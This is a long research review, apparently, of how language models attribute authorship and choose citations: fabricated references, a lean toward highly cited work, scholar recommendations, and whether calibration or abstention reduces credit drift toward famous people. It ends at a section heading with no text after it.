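*Dreaming Up Authors* asked models who wrote real papers. The error rate rose from 34.2% for the first author to 75.5% for the tenth. Last authors, who in many fields lead the research group and are better known than their co-authors, had no advantage. This counts against a simple preference for the most eminent name. The pattern is better explained by how often a name appears with the paper, because people often write only the first author's name followed by "et al."

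The models also padded short author lists. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong, so the true author could have appeared only about a fifth of the time. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave 10 names, of which 7 were wrong. People who work alone fare worst by this measure because they usually lose the credit to two or more others.

Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references list fewer people than real ones. The last author was also 12 percentage points less likely to be more established than the first. A model would be more likely to break the convention of listing the senior author last if it assembled plausible names without much regard to their order than if it merely attached the biggest name in the field to each invented title.

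### Real references lean toward the most cited work

The evidence is much clearer when models give references that exist. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 machine-learning papers, hid the references in their introductions, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a work for each gap. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen.

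The gap in median citations was still 1,257 when the researchers compared each real suggestion with the particular reference it replaced. Some of the original gap could arise because GPT-4 invents a reference whenever the right one is obscure, leaving only cases where the right one is better known. The gap also persisted among works of similar age, title length, team size and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

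Only about 17% of GPT-4's suggested references appeared anywhere in the original paper's reference list. But other real works could suit the same sentence, so the comparison mainly measures skew in which works GPT-4 selects. It comes close to testing for drift only where a sentence needs one particular source.

GPT-4's fabrications were concentrated in gaps where the human authors had cited little-known work, which matches the pattern in quiz questions. The study tracked eight venues, including *Nature* and the leading machine-learning conferences, and the fabricated references named venues outside this group more often than the real references did. This is only a hint that invented works look less prestigious than the real works that models suggest, because venues outside the group are not always minor.

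Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers from all fields and asked for as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in total. About 43% of its suggestions existed. Of these, roughly 90% were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%. The share in the top 1% was more than twice that among the papers' real references.

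Algaba and colleagues also ran a tougher check. If a paper had 30 references and only 12 of GPT-4o's suggestions existed, they compared those 12 with the paper's 12 most-cited references. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations, so GPT-4o was not just reproducing the paper's own references and garbling the obscure ones. It could still have been drawing on the wider literature on the topic and garbling the obscure works there. The works it got right would then be even better known than any single paper's most-cited references.

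GPT-4o also suggested fewer works by the paper's own authors. Researchers often cite their own earlier papers, most of which have modest citation counts, so part of the ordinary gap comes from leaving these out. The comparison with each paper's most-cited references largely avoids this problem.

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, examined how the works in each suggested list cite one another. A program given only this citation structure could tell GPT-4o's lists from human ones just 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it identified lists drawn at random from the same field about 90% of the time. The pattern was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model. So the models seem to favour the best-known works within a topic rather than famous papers in general, which is what one would expect if their prior depends on context.

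### Models that fabricate less may cite more famous work

If models fabricate mainly when they try to cite obscure works, a model that sticks to works it remembers well should fabricate less and cite better-known papers. Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, offers a rough test of this. Ten models answered requests for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser then looked up 69,557 references in three databases.

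| Model | References not confirmed | Median citations of confirmed references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 675 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 362 |

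The two models with the fewest failures cited the most famous work, and the one with the most failures cited nearly the least famous. The rank correlation between failures and fame is about −0.47, but with only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The two GPT-5 models also gave about half as many references as the others. A model that lists fewer works will probably start with the best-known ones, so brevity could explain both the GPT-5 models' accuracy and their choice of works.

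If the relationship is real, it is awkward for developers, because a model could become more accurate partly by leaving out little-known authors. Its users would see fewer errors but a narrower set of names.

The failure rates in the table are higher than the rates of outright invention. Naser counted a reference as fabricated unless it closely matched a database entry, and 58% of those that failed were near matches. In a sample of 75 near matches, an automated web search confirmed 71 as real works. Counting near matches as real reduces the range of failure rates from 11–57% to 9–24% and leaves the correlation at about −0.43. The distinction also matters for who receives credit, because a slightly garbled reference to a real paper may still name the right author.

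Naser compares the models' median citation counts with the 50 to 100 citations typical of papers in these fields. This exaggerates the models' lean toward highly cited papers, because the models were prompted for work that was "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", and a human expert should also have answered that request with papers cited more than usual. The Algaba studies use a fairer comparison, with human reference lists, and the lean there is still large.

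### Recommending scholars

Results are similar when models are asked for people instead of papers. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models from 2023 and 2024 to recommend physicists, three times a day for a month. They checked the names against American Physical Society publication records. When the models were asked for leading experts, or for experts in a given subfield or period, more than 80% of the names belonged to real physicists. Accuracy was lower when the request specified a career stage.

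All six models favoured senior researchers with many publications. Gemma 2 9B included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations. Researchers based in the United States were 30% of the physicists in the records but more than half of those recommended. The models over-represented people with names that software classed as white and under-represented those with Asian names, the largest group in the records.

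The researchers asked for much of this prominence. A request for the "top 5 most influential experts" in physics should return prominent people, such as Nobel laureates. The requests for early-career and senior researchers are more useful because the models could get seniority wrong in either direction. A real person wrongly listed as early-career must be too senior, and one wrongly listed as senior must be too junior. All five models that gave usable answers to both requests were more accurate about senior researchers. This suggests that the people they wrongly listed were more often too senior than too junior, although the error rates also include names that matched nobody.

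Whether the models favoured eminent people depended on the question. When Barolo and colleagues asked for someone similar to a randomly chosen physicist with a female name, the models recommended people who were close to the middle of the field in output and had careers of about ten years. Requests like this also produced more names that matched no physicist. So an obscure cue can lead a model to obscure people, but with some loss of accuracy.

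Rewording the request does not seem to be a general remedy. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier study, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) found that steps users can take themselves replace one problem with another. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in a third study with that main title, note that most existing audits use English and cover a single discipline.

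### Disputed inventions

The language of a question turns out to matter most for the lesser-known candidates. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries that people in different countries credit to different individuals. Russians tend to credit the radio to Alexander Popov, for example, and Italians to Guglielmo Marconi. The researchers put the questions in twelve languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. These are the shares that mentioned each person:

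| Claimant | Asked in the language of the claimant's country | Asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | 99% | 98% |
| Isaac Newton (calculus) | 100% | 100% |

Models mentioned the dominant figures in almost every answer, whatever the language, but how often they mentioned the others depended on the cue. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because models can hardly mention someone more often if they already do so 98% of the time. But the contrast still means an English speaker who asks about the radio is much less likely to hear of Popov than a Russian speaker is, while both will almost certainly hear of Marconi.

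The amount of text about a claimant explains little of the language effect. When Guey and colleagues controlled for the length of each person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, the effect hardly shrank. But a single article is a poor proxy for everything written about a person in that language, so this result is only weak evidence against the frequency view.

Only 4.6% of answers credited one person as the undisputed inventor and left out the rivals. Most questions named two claimants, which made this less likely. When the question only asked who invented something, the share rose to 11.2%. It was highest for insulin (23.6%) and the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%), where one claimant is far better known in English than the others. For the radio, it was 0.8%.

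These questions have no agreed right answer, so they cannot measure drift, but the responses show that current models often mention the less famous candidate. At least in well-documented disputes, models rarely replace lesser-known claimants outright, and the main risk is that models answering in another language leave them out.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test of drift would ask models who wrote real works, then record both who lost the credit and who gained it.

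Researchers would have to draw the papers at random from the literature of a few fields, which would avoid the excess of obscure right answers in the multiple-choice tests. Single-author papers would be simplest, because each has only one right name.

Each model would see the title and abstract, without access to search, and could say it didn't know. The researchers would then identify every person named, using permanent researcher identifiers where possible to avoid merging people who share a name. They would put invented people in one separate category and real people who have never worked on the topic in another, since those matches are likely to be accidental.

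For the remaining errors, one would count how often credit moved up, to someone more prominent than the true author, and how often it moved down:

net drift = (up − down) ÷ (up + down)

A model that guesses in proportion to how much each person has written would score about zero. A split of 55 to 45 would give a score of 0.10. An 80% chance of detecting that split would require about 800 errors, and somewhat more if many involved the same authors. At the error rates in *Dreaming Up Authors*, a few thousand questions would produce enough errors.

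Adding papers published after the model's training data ends would help explain why credit shifts toward more prominent people. The model cannot have stored who wrote these papers, so it must guess. If credit still shifted toward more prominent people, the guesses themselves would favour them, as they would if the model always gave the likeliest name. If the shift appeared only for older papers, it would more likely be because the model had stored prominent authors' names more reliably.

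The same method would work for films, songs and quotations. Berman and colleagues may already have the data for quotations. Comparing the fame of the wrong authors in their results with that of the right ones would be an easy first test of whether models misattribute quotations to famous people like Churchill as readily as people do.

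## Whether skewed attributions strengthen existing hierarchies

If models steadily give prominent people a little too much credit, those people's share rises and then levels off. The gap keeps widening only if each extra citation makes the next one more likely.

There is good evidence that science works partly in this way. Language models could add to the process, probably far more through the real references they choose than through the ones they invent. But it is unclear whether the models have made published reference lists more unequal, and a large study of authors who use language models found slight evidence of the opposite.

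### How recognition attracts recognition

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton named this process after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Much of the evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist said that the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people".

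The laureates said that when a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, readers remember the famous name. They also said that when two scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the credit. One laureate had first lost credit to famous physicists and later received it for other people's ideas.

Merton's paper was itself something of an example of the effect it described. He later acknowledged that it drew so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been listed as a co-author.

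Merton also thought the effect was useful, because scientists can read very little of what their colleagues publish (any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals), and a famous name helps a good finding get noticed. This defence could apply to a model that recommends a well-known paper, but not to one that invents a reference, since the famous name then directs readers to a paper that doesn't exist.

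The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into mathematics. Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), assumed that success breeds success at a fixed rate. In a slightly more general form of the rule, a paper that has k citations gains the next one with a probability proportional to

k + a

The constant a gives papers with no citations a chance of getting their first. Price counted publication as a paper's first success, which makes a equal to 1, but noted that other values were possible. With a = 1, a paper with 99 citations is a hundred times as likely to gain the next citation as a paper with none.

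Suppose that each new paper makes m references. The average paper then has m citations, and the weights k + a add up to m + a per paper. If p_k is the share of papers with k citations, each new paper moves, on average,

m × (k + a) × p_k ÷ (m + a)

papers from k citations to k + 1. For the shares to stay stable while the literature grows, papers must arrive at each level a little faster than they leave it. Working this out gives

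p_k ÷ p_(k−1) = (k + a − 1) ÷ (k + a + 1 + a/m)

When k is large, this ratio is close to 1 − (2 + a/m)/k, so the share of papers with k citations falls roughly as

k^−(2 + a/m)

(Price wrote the exponent as m + 2, with m standing for 1 divided by the number of references per paper.)

Citations are distributed more unequally when a is smaller. With 20 references per paper and a = 1, the exponent is 2.05, and about one in eleven of the papers with at least 100 citations has at least 1,000. If a were 20, the exponent would be 3 and the figure would be one in a hundred.

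This inequality arises even if every paper is equally good, and even without language models. A model that followed the same rule as people would leave it unchanged. Models make the literature more unequal only if they favour well-cited papers more strongly than people do, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o did in the experiments by Algaba and colleagues.

Price's rule uses only the first half of the verse from Matthew, in which those who have are given more. Price treated the lack of a citation as a non-event, so a paper that goes uncited loses nothing it already had. Selection skew works the same way, since authors whom a model omits keep their existing citations but fall behind. Attributing someone else's work to a famous author is closer to the full verse because it takes credit away from a particular person. Even then, a citation database that matches references by title may count the citation for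 the right paper, in which case the real author loses recognition among readers but not in citation counts.

### Whether status itself attracts citations

Highly cited papers may tend to gain more citations because of their authors' status or because they are better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which an author's status changes but the work does not.

*Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2013) compared papers that biomedical researchers had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar papers by researchers who had not won one. The appointment could not have improved papers that were already in print, but it did raise their citations, so status matters. The increase was small and short-lived, however, so the study doesn't suggest that a single honour sets off a runaway process.

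Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, studied an earlier step, how researchers judge the papers they cite. They asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. A random subset of respondents saw how many citations each work had and how it ranked in its field. Seeing these numbers lowered ratings of quality, significance, generality and novelty for works in the less-cited half of their field, but made little difference for the rest.

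The experiment measured opinions rather than later citations, so it supports one step in the argument, that low citation counts lead to low opinions of a paper, but doesn't show how many citations the paper loses as a result. The respondents had also already chosen to cite these works, and only about 15% of the authors contacted finished the survey.

The same survey found that over half of references had only minor or very minor influence on the research. The chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% at one citation to 15.6% at 1,000. Researchers often found the less influential works late in a project, through database searches, when they needed support for a point they had already decided to make.

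A busy author could easily hand this kind of search to a language model. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that lightly cited papers disproportionately get their citations this way, so models may be taking over the searches that obscure papers most depend on. If so, the effect on obscure papers may be larger than the overall number of AI-chosen references suggests, but nobody seems to have tested this.

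### Fabricated references in the permanent record

A fabricated reference can affect anyone's standing only if it survives long enough for people or databases to use it. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into PubMed Central and estimated that 85.3% of the fabrications were still there after publication. The method cannot identify individual fabrications, so some of these may be real works that the databases lack, which authors would have had no reason to remove. But even if the true figure is much lower, peer review clearly misses many fabrications.

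Screening before publication also misses most fabricated references. On arXiv, submissions that moderators reject contain them at a much higher rate than accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of fabrications still get through. Among biomedical journals, the rate of fabricated references is markedly lower in the most influential tenth and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

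What happens next depends on the database. Tay explains that Google Scholar can create a record for a cited work even when it cannot find the work itself. This is useful for old books and other sources that exist only in print, but it can also give an invented paper an entry and a citation count. Later authors may see the entry, assume the paper exists and cite it too. Some of the papers citing the nonexistent work attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva are dated 2019 and 2021, so people can probably keep citing such a reference without a chatbot's involvement. However, those papers come from poor sources, and their dates may be wrong.

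Zhao and colleagues found that these records have become much more common since 2024. Their count may miss some of the most widely copied fabrications, because they accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create records for works they cannot find, so a fabricated reference normally adds nothing to anyone's citation count there. But if the reference resembles a real paper closely enough for the software to link the two, the real paper gains a false citation. There is no obvious reason why that paper should always be a famous one.

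### Why real references matter more

Fabrications made up between 0.21% and 1.91% of references in August 2025, depending on the source, so even a large bias among them can't change the overall distribution of credit much.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 30% of genuine references go to the most-cited 1% of papers. Suppose also that databases mistakenly credited every fabricated reference to one of those papers, which is far worse than anything the evidence suggests. The top papers' share would rise from 30% to 30.3% at arXiv's fabrication rate of 0.39%, and to 31.3% at SSRN's rate of 1.91%.

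Real references could have a much larger effect. If models chose 20% of all references and gave 60% of those to the top papers, the top share would become

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

The 60% and 30% are close to what Algaba and colleagues found for GPT-4o and for human authors, but the 20% is a guess because nobody knows how many published references a model chose. If models chose 5% of references, the top share would be 31.5%, and if they chose 50%, it would be 45%. Authors also reject some of a model's suggestions, which could make the effect larger if they are quicker to discard obscure papers, or smaller if they are quicker to discard obvious ones.

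The calculation so far leaves out cumulative advantage. If people keep giving 30% of their own references to the top papers, the overall share stays at 36%. But people learn what to cite partly from other papers' reference lists. Suppose that in each new round of papers, people match the overall share of the round before, while models stay at 60%. The top papers' share then rises from 36% to about 41%, then 45%, and approaches 60%. Real authors wouldn't copy so closely, but in the long run their response to what they read matters as much as the models' initial bias.

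The direct evidence that this is happening in published papers is thin and comes from Zhao and colleagues. They found that the valid references in papers with fabrications lean more toward prominent authors than the references in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists. But they call this evidence suggestive, and the citing authors' inexperience could also explain the difference.

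The number of papers with fabrications seems to be growing. Researchers who cite fabricated works used to publish much less than comparable colleagues, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. On arXiv, their output relative to those colleagues had nearly doubled. If their valid references are more skewed, they now have more influence on the overall distribution of references than they would have had a few years ago.

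### What later models learn from earlier ones

Developers train new models partly on scientific papers, including papers that earlier models helped to write. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models could learn today's fabricated references. Tay doubts that this happens much, because any one false reference is a tiny part of the training text. Evidence that models recall facts poorly when only a few documents contain them supports that doubt. A false reference that dozens of papers copied would be a bigger concern.

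Skewed real references don't face the same obstacle, because they add to names that already appear many times in training data. But the effect from one generation of models to the next is probably small. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If the top papers' share of references rose from 30% to 36%, they would get 20% more mentions, which at that rate would improve recall of them by about 0.8 points. The remaining papers would get 9% fewer mentions, which would lower recall of them by about 0.4 points.

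Even this estimate is probably too high, since citations are only some of the text about a paper, and names in long lists seem to have little effect on what a model learns. Training also makes the feedback slow and uneven. When a model answers from memory, citations that appear after its training data end can't affect its answers until developers release a new version.

### Eleven rounds of AI-written papers

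In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a literature that gradually fills with AI-written papers. They started with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model on another's outputs. In each round, a model wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, it saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The new pieces then joined the pool for the next round.

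The researchers kept the papers' real titles and abstracts but removed ordinary signs of status by inventing authors, assigning random years, and hiding the journals and citation counts. They compared each model's choices with random picks from the same sets of 30.

All eleven models in the first round concentrated their citations. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23.3–30.2% of them, compared with 15.6% for random picks. The models also largely favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. They favoured papers on core methods over those on applications.

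Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the sets, and 18.9% of their citations went to the top tenth of papers, close to the 18.7% expected from random picks. One expert did 41 of the 53 sets, but the result was similar without that person. The models' preferences therefore don't simply reflect which papers any competent reader would choose.

Eight of the models continued for eleven more rounds. The table gives their results at the start and at the end:

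| | First round | After eleven more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth's share of citations, random picks | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Top tenth's share of citations, models | 24.3–30.2% | 31.1–40.3% |
| How often models cited an original paper they saw | 33% | 63% |
| Original papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

The models' final figures look much more unequal, but random picks also became more concentrated. Each round had about 1,200 citations for 1,440 papers, so many papers got none by chance alone. The models' bias persisted without growing, with an excess over random picks of 9 to 15 percentage points at the start and 2 to 11 points at the end.

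Models became nearly twice as likely to cite an original paper when they were shown one, partly because each set now contained fewer of the other originals they tended to cite. But they were shown originals much less often, so the originals' share of all citations fell sharply. That share was still higher than the originals' share of the pool, which was only 8% by then.

This simulation does not test cumulative advantage, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later set. It also can't show whether models prefer famous papers, because the originals all had between 50 and 500 citations, which excludes both obscure works and classics.

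The models may have learned which kinds of papers people tend to cite, or they may have developed shared preferences of their own. Rewording the titles and abstracts barely changed GPT-5 mini's preferences, so they didn't simply depend on familiar phrases. But the models' preferences correlated much less for the AI-written papers (0.20) than for the real ones (0.68), which might mean that part of the agreement comes from what the models learned about the real papers in training.

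A bias shared across models matters for hierarchies even if it is unrelated to fame. Many authors using similar models would pass over the same papers, whereas human readers with different preferences spread their citations more widely. Using several models helps only a little. An equal mixture of all eleven models removed 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists, and the best mixture left more than half of it.

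### Evidence that AI users cite less famous work

The main evidence against entrenchment comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). They identified authors on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing, then compared changes in these authors' reference lists with changes in the lists of authors whose abstracts showed no such signs.

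After adopting language models, authors cited works that were on average 0.379 years newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact on a logarithmic scale. Adopters were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, although this difference was not statistically significant on SSRN. The researchers conclude that AI assistance leads scholars to a more diverse body of knowledge.

The difference in citations is too small to support much of that conclusion. The study counted each work's citations up to July 2024, which gave younger works less time to collect them, and the main analysis did not adjust for age. If a typical reference were eight years old and had gained citations at a steady rate, being 0.379 years younger would by itself lower its count by nearly 5%, about twice the reported difference. The result is therefore good evidence that adopters cited newer work, but it only weakly supports the claim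 that they chose less famous papers from any given year.

The cause of the change is also uncertain. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been moving into newer topics anyway. Many probably used it only to polish their English, which would have had little effect on their references. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading requires assumptions that are hard to satisfy.

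Their second test avoids some of these problems. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The researchers compared people who reached arXiv papers through Bing with people who came through Google, before and after the change. After the launch, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often. The papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations, though age could again explain some of the drop in citations. This is a better experiment because users did not choose when the chatbot launched. But the researchers measured which works people opened, not which they cited, and the chatbot could search the web, so the result is weak evidence about models that suggest references from memory.

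These findings seem to conflict with the skew that Zhao and colleagues found in valid references. Four researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival teams, and both results could be right for several reasons:

- The *Science* study covers everyone whose abstracts show signs of AI writing. The later study picks out papers with fabricated references, whose authors probably let a model choose sources and did not check them.
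- The *Science* data end in June 2024, just as fabrication began to rise most steeply.
- The *Science* study follows the same authors over time, while the later one compares different authors, who may have had different habits to begin with.
- The two studies measure different kinds of prominence. One counts citations to the works in the reference list, and the other looks at the records of the people who wrote them. A new paper by a famous scientist has few citations and a very prominent author.

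Most likely, light use of AI, or use with a search engine, has had little effect on how famous the cited works are, while letting a model choose references from memory pushes authors toward citing well-known people. The overall effect therefore depends heavily on how common the second kind of use has become since mid-2024, which is unknown.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that researchers who adopted AI posted more papers, by an estimated 36% on arXiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase was especially large for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive, probably because AI reduces the disadvantage of writing in a second language. Posting more papers could help some researchers whom the current system disadvantages, even if models rarely recommend their work.

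Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful research, but among AI-assisted papers, more complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication. The researchers worry that editors and reviewers will instead rely on an author's reputation and institution. If they do, AI would strengthen the hierarchy even if every reference were fair.

### More famous work, but fewer friends

Models don't copy all the biases in human citation habits. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers presented at language-technology conferences in 2025. They gave six models the surrounding sentences and some details of the paper, then had each model write a replacement sentence and suggest as many real works as the original had cited.

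The models generally chose more famous works than the human authors had. The gap was largest when a sentence used a work as support. In those cases, the works DeepSeek V3.2 chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose. When a sentence criticised a work or contrasted it with the authors' own, the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less-cited works than people did. These figures cover only the suggestions that the researchers could match to a real publication, which made up 40% to 82% of suggestions, depending on the model.

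The models also criticised or contrasted less often than people did, in 11–17% of their citation sentences compared with 19%. They turned 12–31% of the critical original sentences into endorsements. If authors keep these sentences, prominent work could receive more praise and less scrutiny, although the study did not measure what authors would publish.

Personal connections affected the models' citations much less than people's. Liu and colleagues used co-authorship records to measure how closely the citing and cited authors were connected. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, compared with 0.5–1.6% for the models. These shares cover only the minority of citations that the researchers could place in the co-authorship network, which leaves out many early-career and non-Western authors.

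A newcomer's first citations often come from their own later papers or from colleagues. In Price's rule, these citations are part of what the constant a represents, the chance that a paper with no citations gets one. If models give those citations to strangers who are already famous instead, newcomers may be worse off, even though citing one's friends is one way that a hierarchy maintains itself.

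A more extreme version of Price's rule shows how this could change the literature over time. If papers make 30 references each and a is 15 for people, the exponent is 2.5, and about one in 32 papers with at least 100 citations has at least 1,000. If models chose 20% of the references and never cited a paper that had no citations yet (a = 0), the exponent would fall to 2.36 and the share would rise to one in 23. These are again only illustrations, but they suggest that moderate use of models would make the literature somewhat more unequal without giving all the citations to a few papers.

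### Effects on careers

None of these studies shows whether skewed references affect who gets a job, a grant or a promotion. Committees look at citation counts, so an effect is plausible, but it could easily be too small to matter to most researchers. In the earlier illustration, papers outside the top 1% received 64% of citations instead of 70%. A researcher with 20 citations a year would lose fewer than two, while chance alone could move the total by four or five in either direction.

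Losses might still matter near a cutoff, or early in a career, when a researcher has few citations. Merton thought the Matthew effect does its harm mainly at this stage. Early-career researchers are therefore most at risk, and their losses would also be the hardest to detect.

A good study would compare researchers who are equally accomplished but unequally represented in a model's training data. Training cutoffs could make this possible, because some researchers gain a Wikipedia page or a burst of news coverage shortly before the cutoff, and similar researchers gain theirs shortly after. If the first group then gained more citations, mainly from papers that show signs of AI use, the model would be the likely cause. The study would then follow both groups' grants, jobs and promotions for several years.

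Companies that make AI research tools could provide more direct evidence. Their records would show which papers a tool suggested and which ones authors kept. A company could also randomize the order of equally suitable papers and see whether those near the top later gained more citations. If they did, and kept gaining citations from authors who had never used the tool, that would be cumulative advantage.

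## Whether calibration and abstention reduce the drift

Better calibration alone does not change which people a model wrongly credits. Abstention reduces the number of false attributions, but the remaining ones could lean further toward famous people. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. The indirect evidence is mixed, though some of it suggests that models are better at abstaining on obscure subjects than on familiar ones.

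### A calibrated model can still favour the famous

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 60% confidence, 60% should be correct. A model can meet this definition even if most of the other 40% wrongly credit famous people.

Suppose a model is asked who wrote a quotation. It gives one famous candidate a probability of 0.6 and each of forty obscure candidates 0.01, and over many such questions these probabilities match how often each candidate is the right answer. If the model answers whenever its confidence is above 0.5, it names the famous candidate every time. In 100 questions it is right 60 times, and all 40 errors credit the famous person with an obscure person's line. With a threshold of 0.75, the model never answers, which removes the 40 errors but also the 60 right answers.

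If the model instead picked names at random according to the same probabilities, it would wrongly credit the famous candidate as often as it wrongly credited someone else in that candidate's place, and there would be no drift. The probabilities are equally well calibrated in both cases, so the drift depends entirely on how the model turns them into answers.

Simply marking down famous names would be a poor remedy. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* proposes a correction that treats a model's probability for an option as having two parts:

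probability ∝ popularity prior × belief apart from popularity

The method estimates the first part and divides it out. This raised accuracy by as much as 54.1 percentage points, but gains that large came from tests designed so that the popular options were wrong. In the quotation example, the famous candidate is the most likely author, so naming one of the obscure candidates instead would cut the number of right answers from 60 to 1.

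### What a threshold does across many questions

Models usually remember some answers and guess others. In the earlier example of 100 papers, author A wrote 50 and 50 other people wrote one each. Suppose again that the model recalls 55% of A's papers and 25% of the others, and guesses in proportion to output when recall fails. When it guesses A, it is right 37.5% of the time. When it guesses anyone else, it is right about 1% of the time. If its confidence reflects these rates, and it is certain of what it recalls, thresholds have these effects per 100 papers:

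| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrongly credits A | Other errors | No answer | A's share of names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 18.8 | 29.6 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 30% | 51.2 | 18.8 | 0 | 30 | 82% |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 69% |

The 30% threshold removes about 60% of the errors and almost no right answers. But the errors it removes all took credit from A or mixed up two other authors, and every remaining error falsely credits A.

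The 50% threshold removes all the errors, and so removes the drift. A wrote half of the papers but still receives 69% of the credit, because the model remembers A's papers better. The selection skew is therefore greater than it would be if the model answered everything correctly.

### Whether confidence follows fame

Real models are not this well calibrated. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, the average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. The researchers also checked whether confidence in a wrong answer rose with its popularity, or with how often it appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. These are the ranges of correlations across models, with the other measures held fixed:

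| Question | Popularity of the wrong answer | Appearances with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Performer of a song | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Birthplace of a player | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, a confidence threshold would tend to keep wrong answers with strong ties to the subject and, in most of the models, more famous wrong answers. Birthplaces had the largest drift, but confidence in those answers hardly depended on fame or ties to the subject, so a threshold would probably remove famous and obscure cities at similar rates.

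Ni and colleagues then tried two standard recalibration methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which learn from examples how to convert raw confidence into a better estimate. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.356 to 0.105, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.038. But the share of answers that the confidence scores correctly sorted into right and wrong stayed at 77.08%.

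The drift stayed the same because these calibration methods change the confidence scores but keep the answers in essentially the same order. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 might become 0.5 and 0.2, but the first answer still ranks above the second. If the model declines to answer the half of the questions on which it is least confident, it declines the same ones as before. This kind of calibration therefore cannot change whom the model wrongly credits in its remaining errors, as long as it answers the same number of questions.

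Adding information about popularity did change the order and raised the share sorted correctly to 83.72%. It is doubtful that this would help lesser-known people. For films and songs, GPT-3.5's right answers were typically more prominent than its wrong ones, so a filter trained on these data would probably learn to favor famous names. For birthplaces, the wrong cities were more prominent, so it might learn to favor less prominent ones. In a related comparison, counts of how often the answer and subject appear together improved the sorting by 3.4 points when the filter had been trained on the same kind of question, but by only 0.8 points on new kinds. Ni and colleagues did not test whether filtering changed the drift.

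*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports calibration by the popularity of the chosen answer. Average confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59 in all three popularity bands, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. Most versions of the test made the most popular option wrong, so even a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions could look extremely overconfident about famous names here. The similar confidence across bands is more informative, because it means that a confidence threshold would not have singled out the popular wrong answers for removal.

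### Whether models can tell what they know

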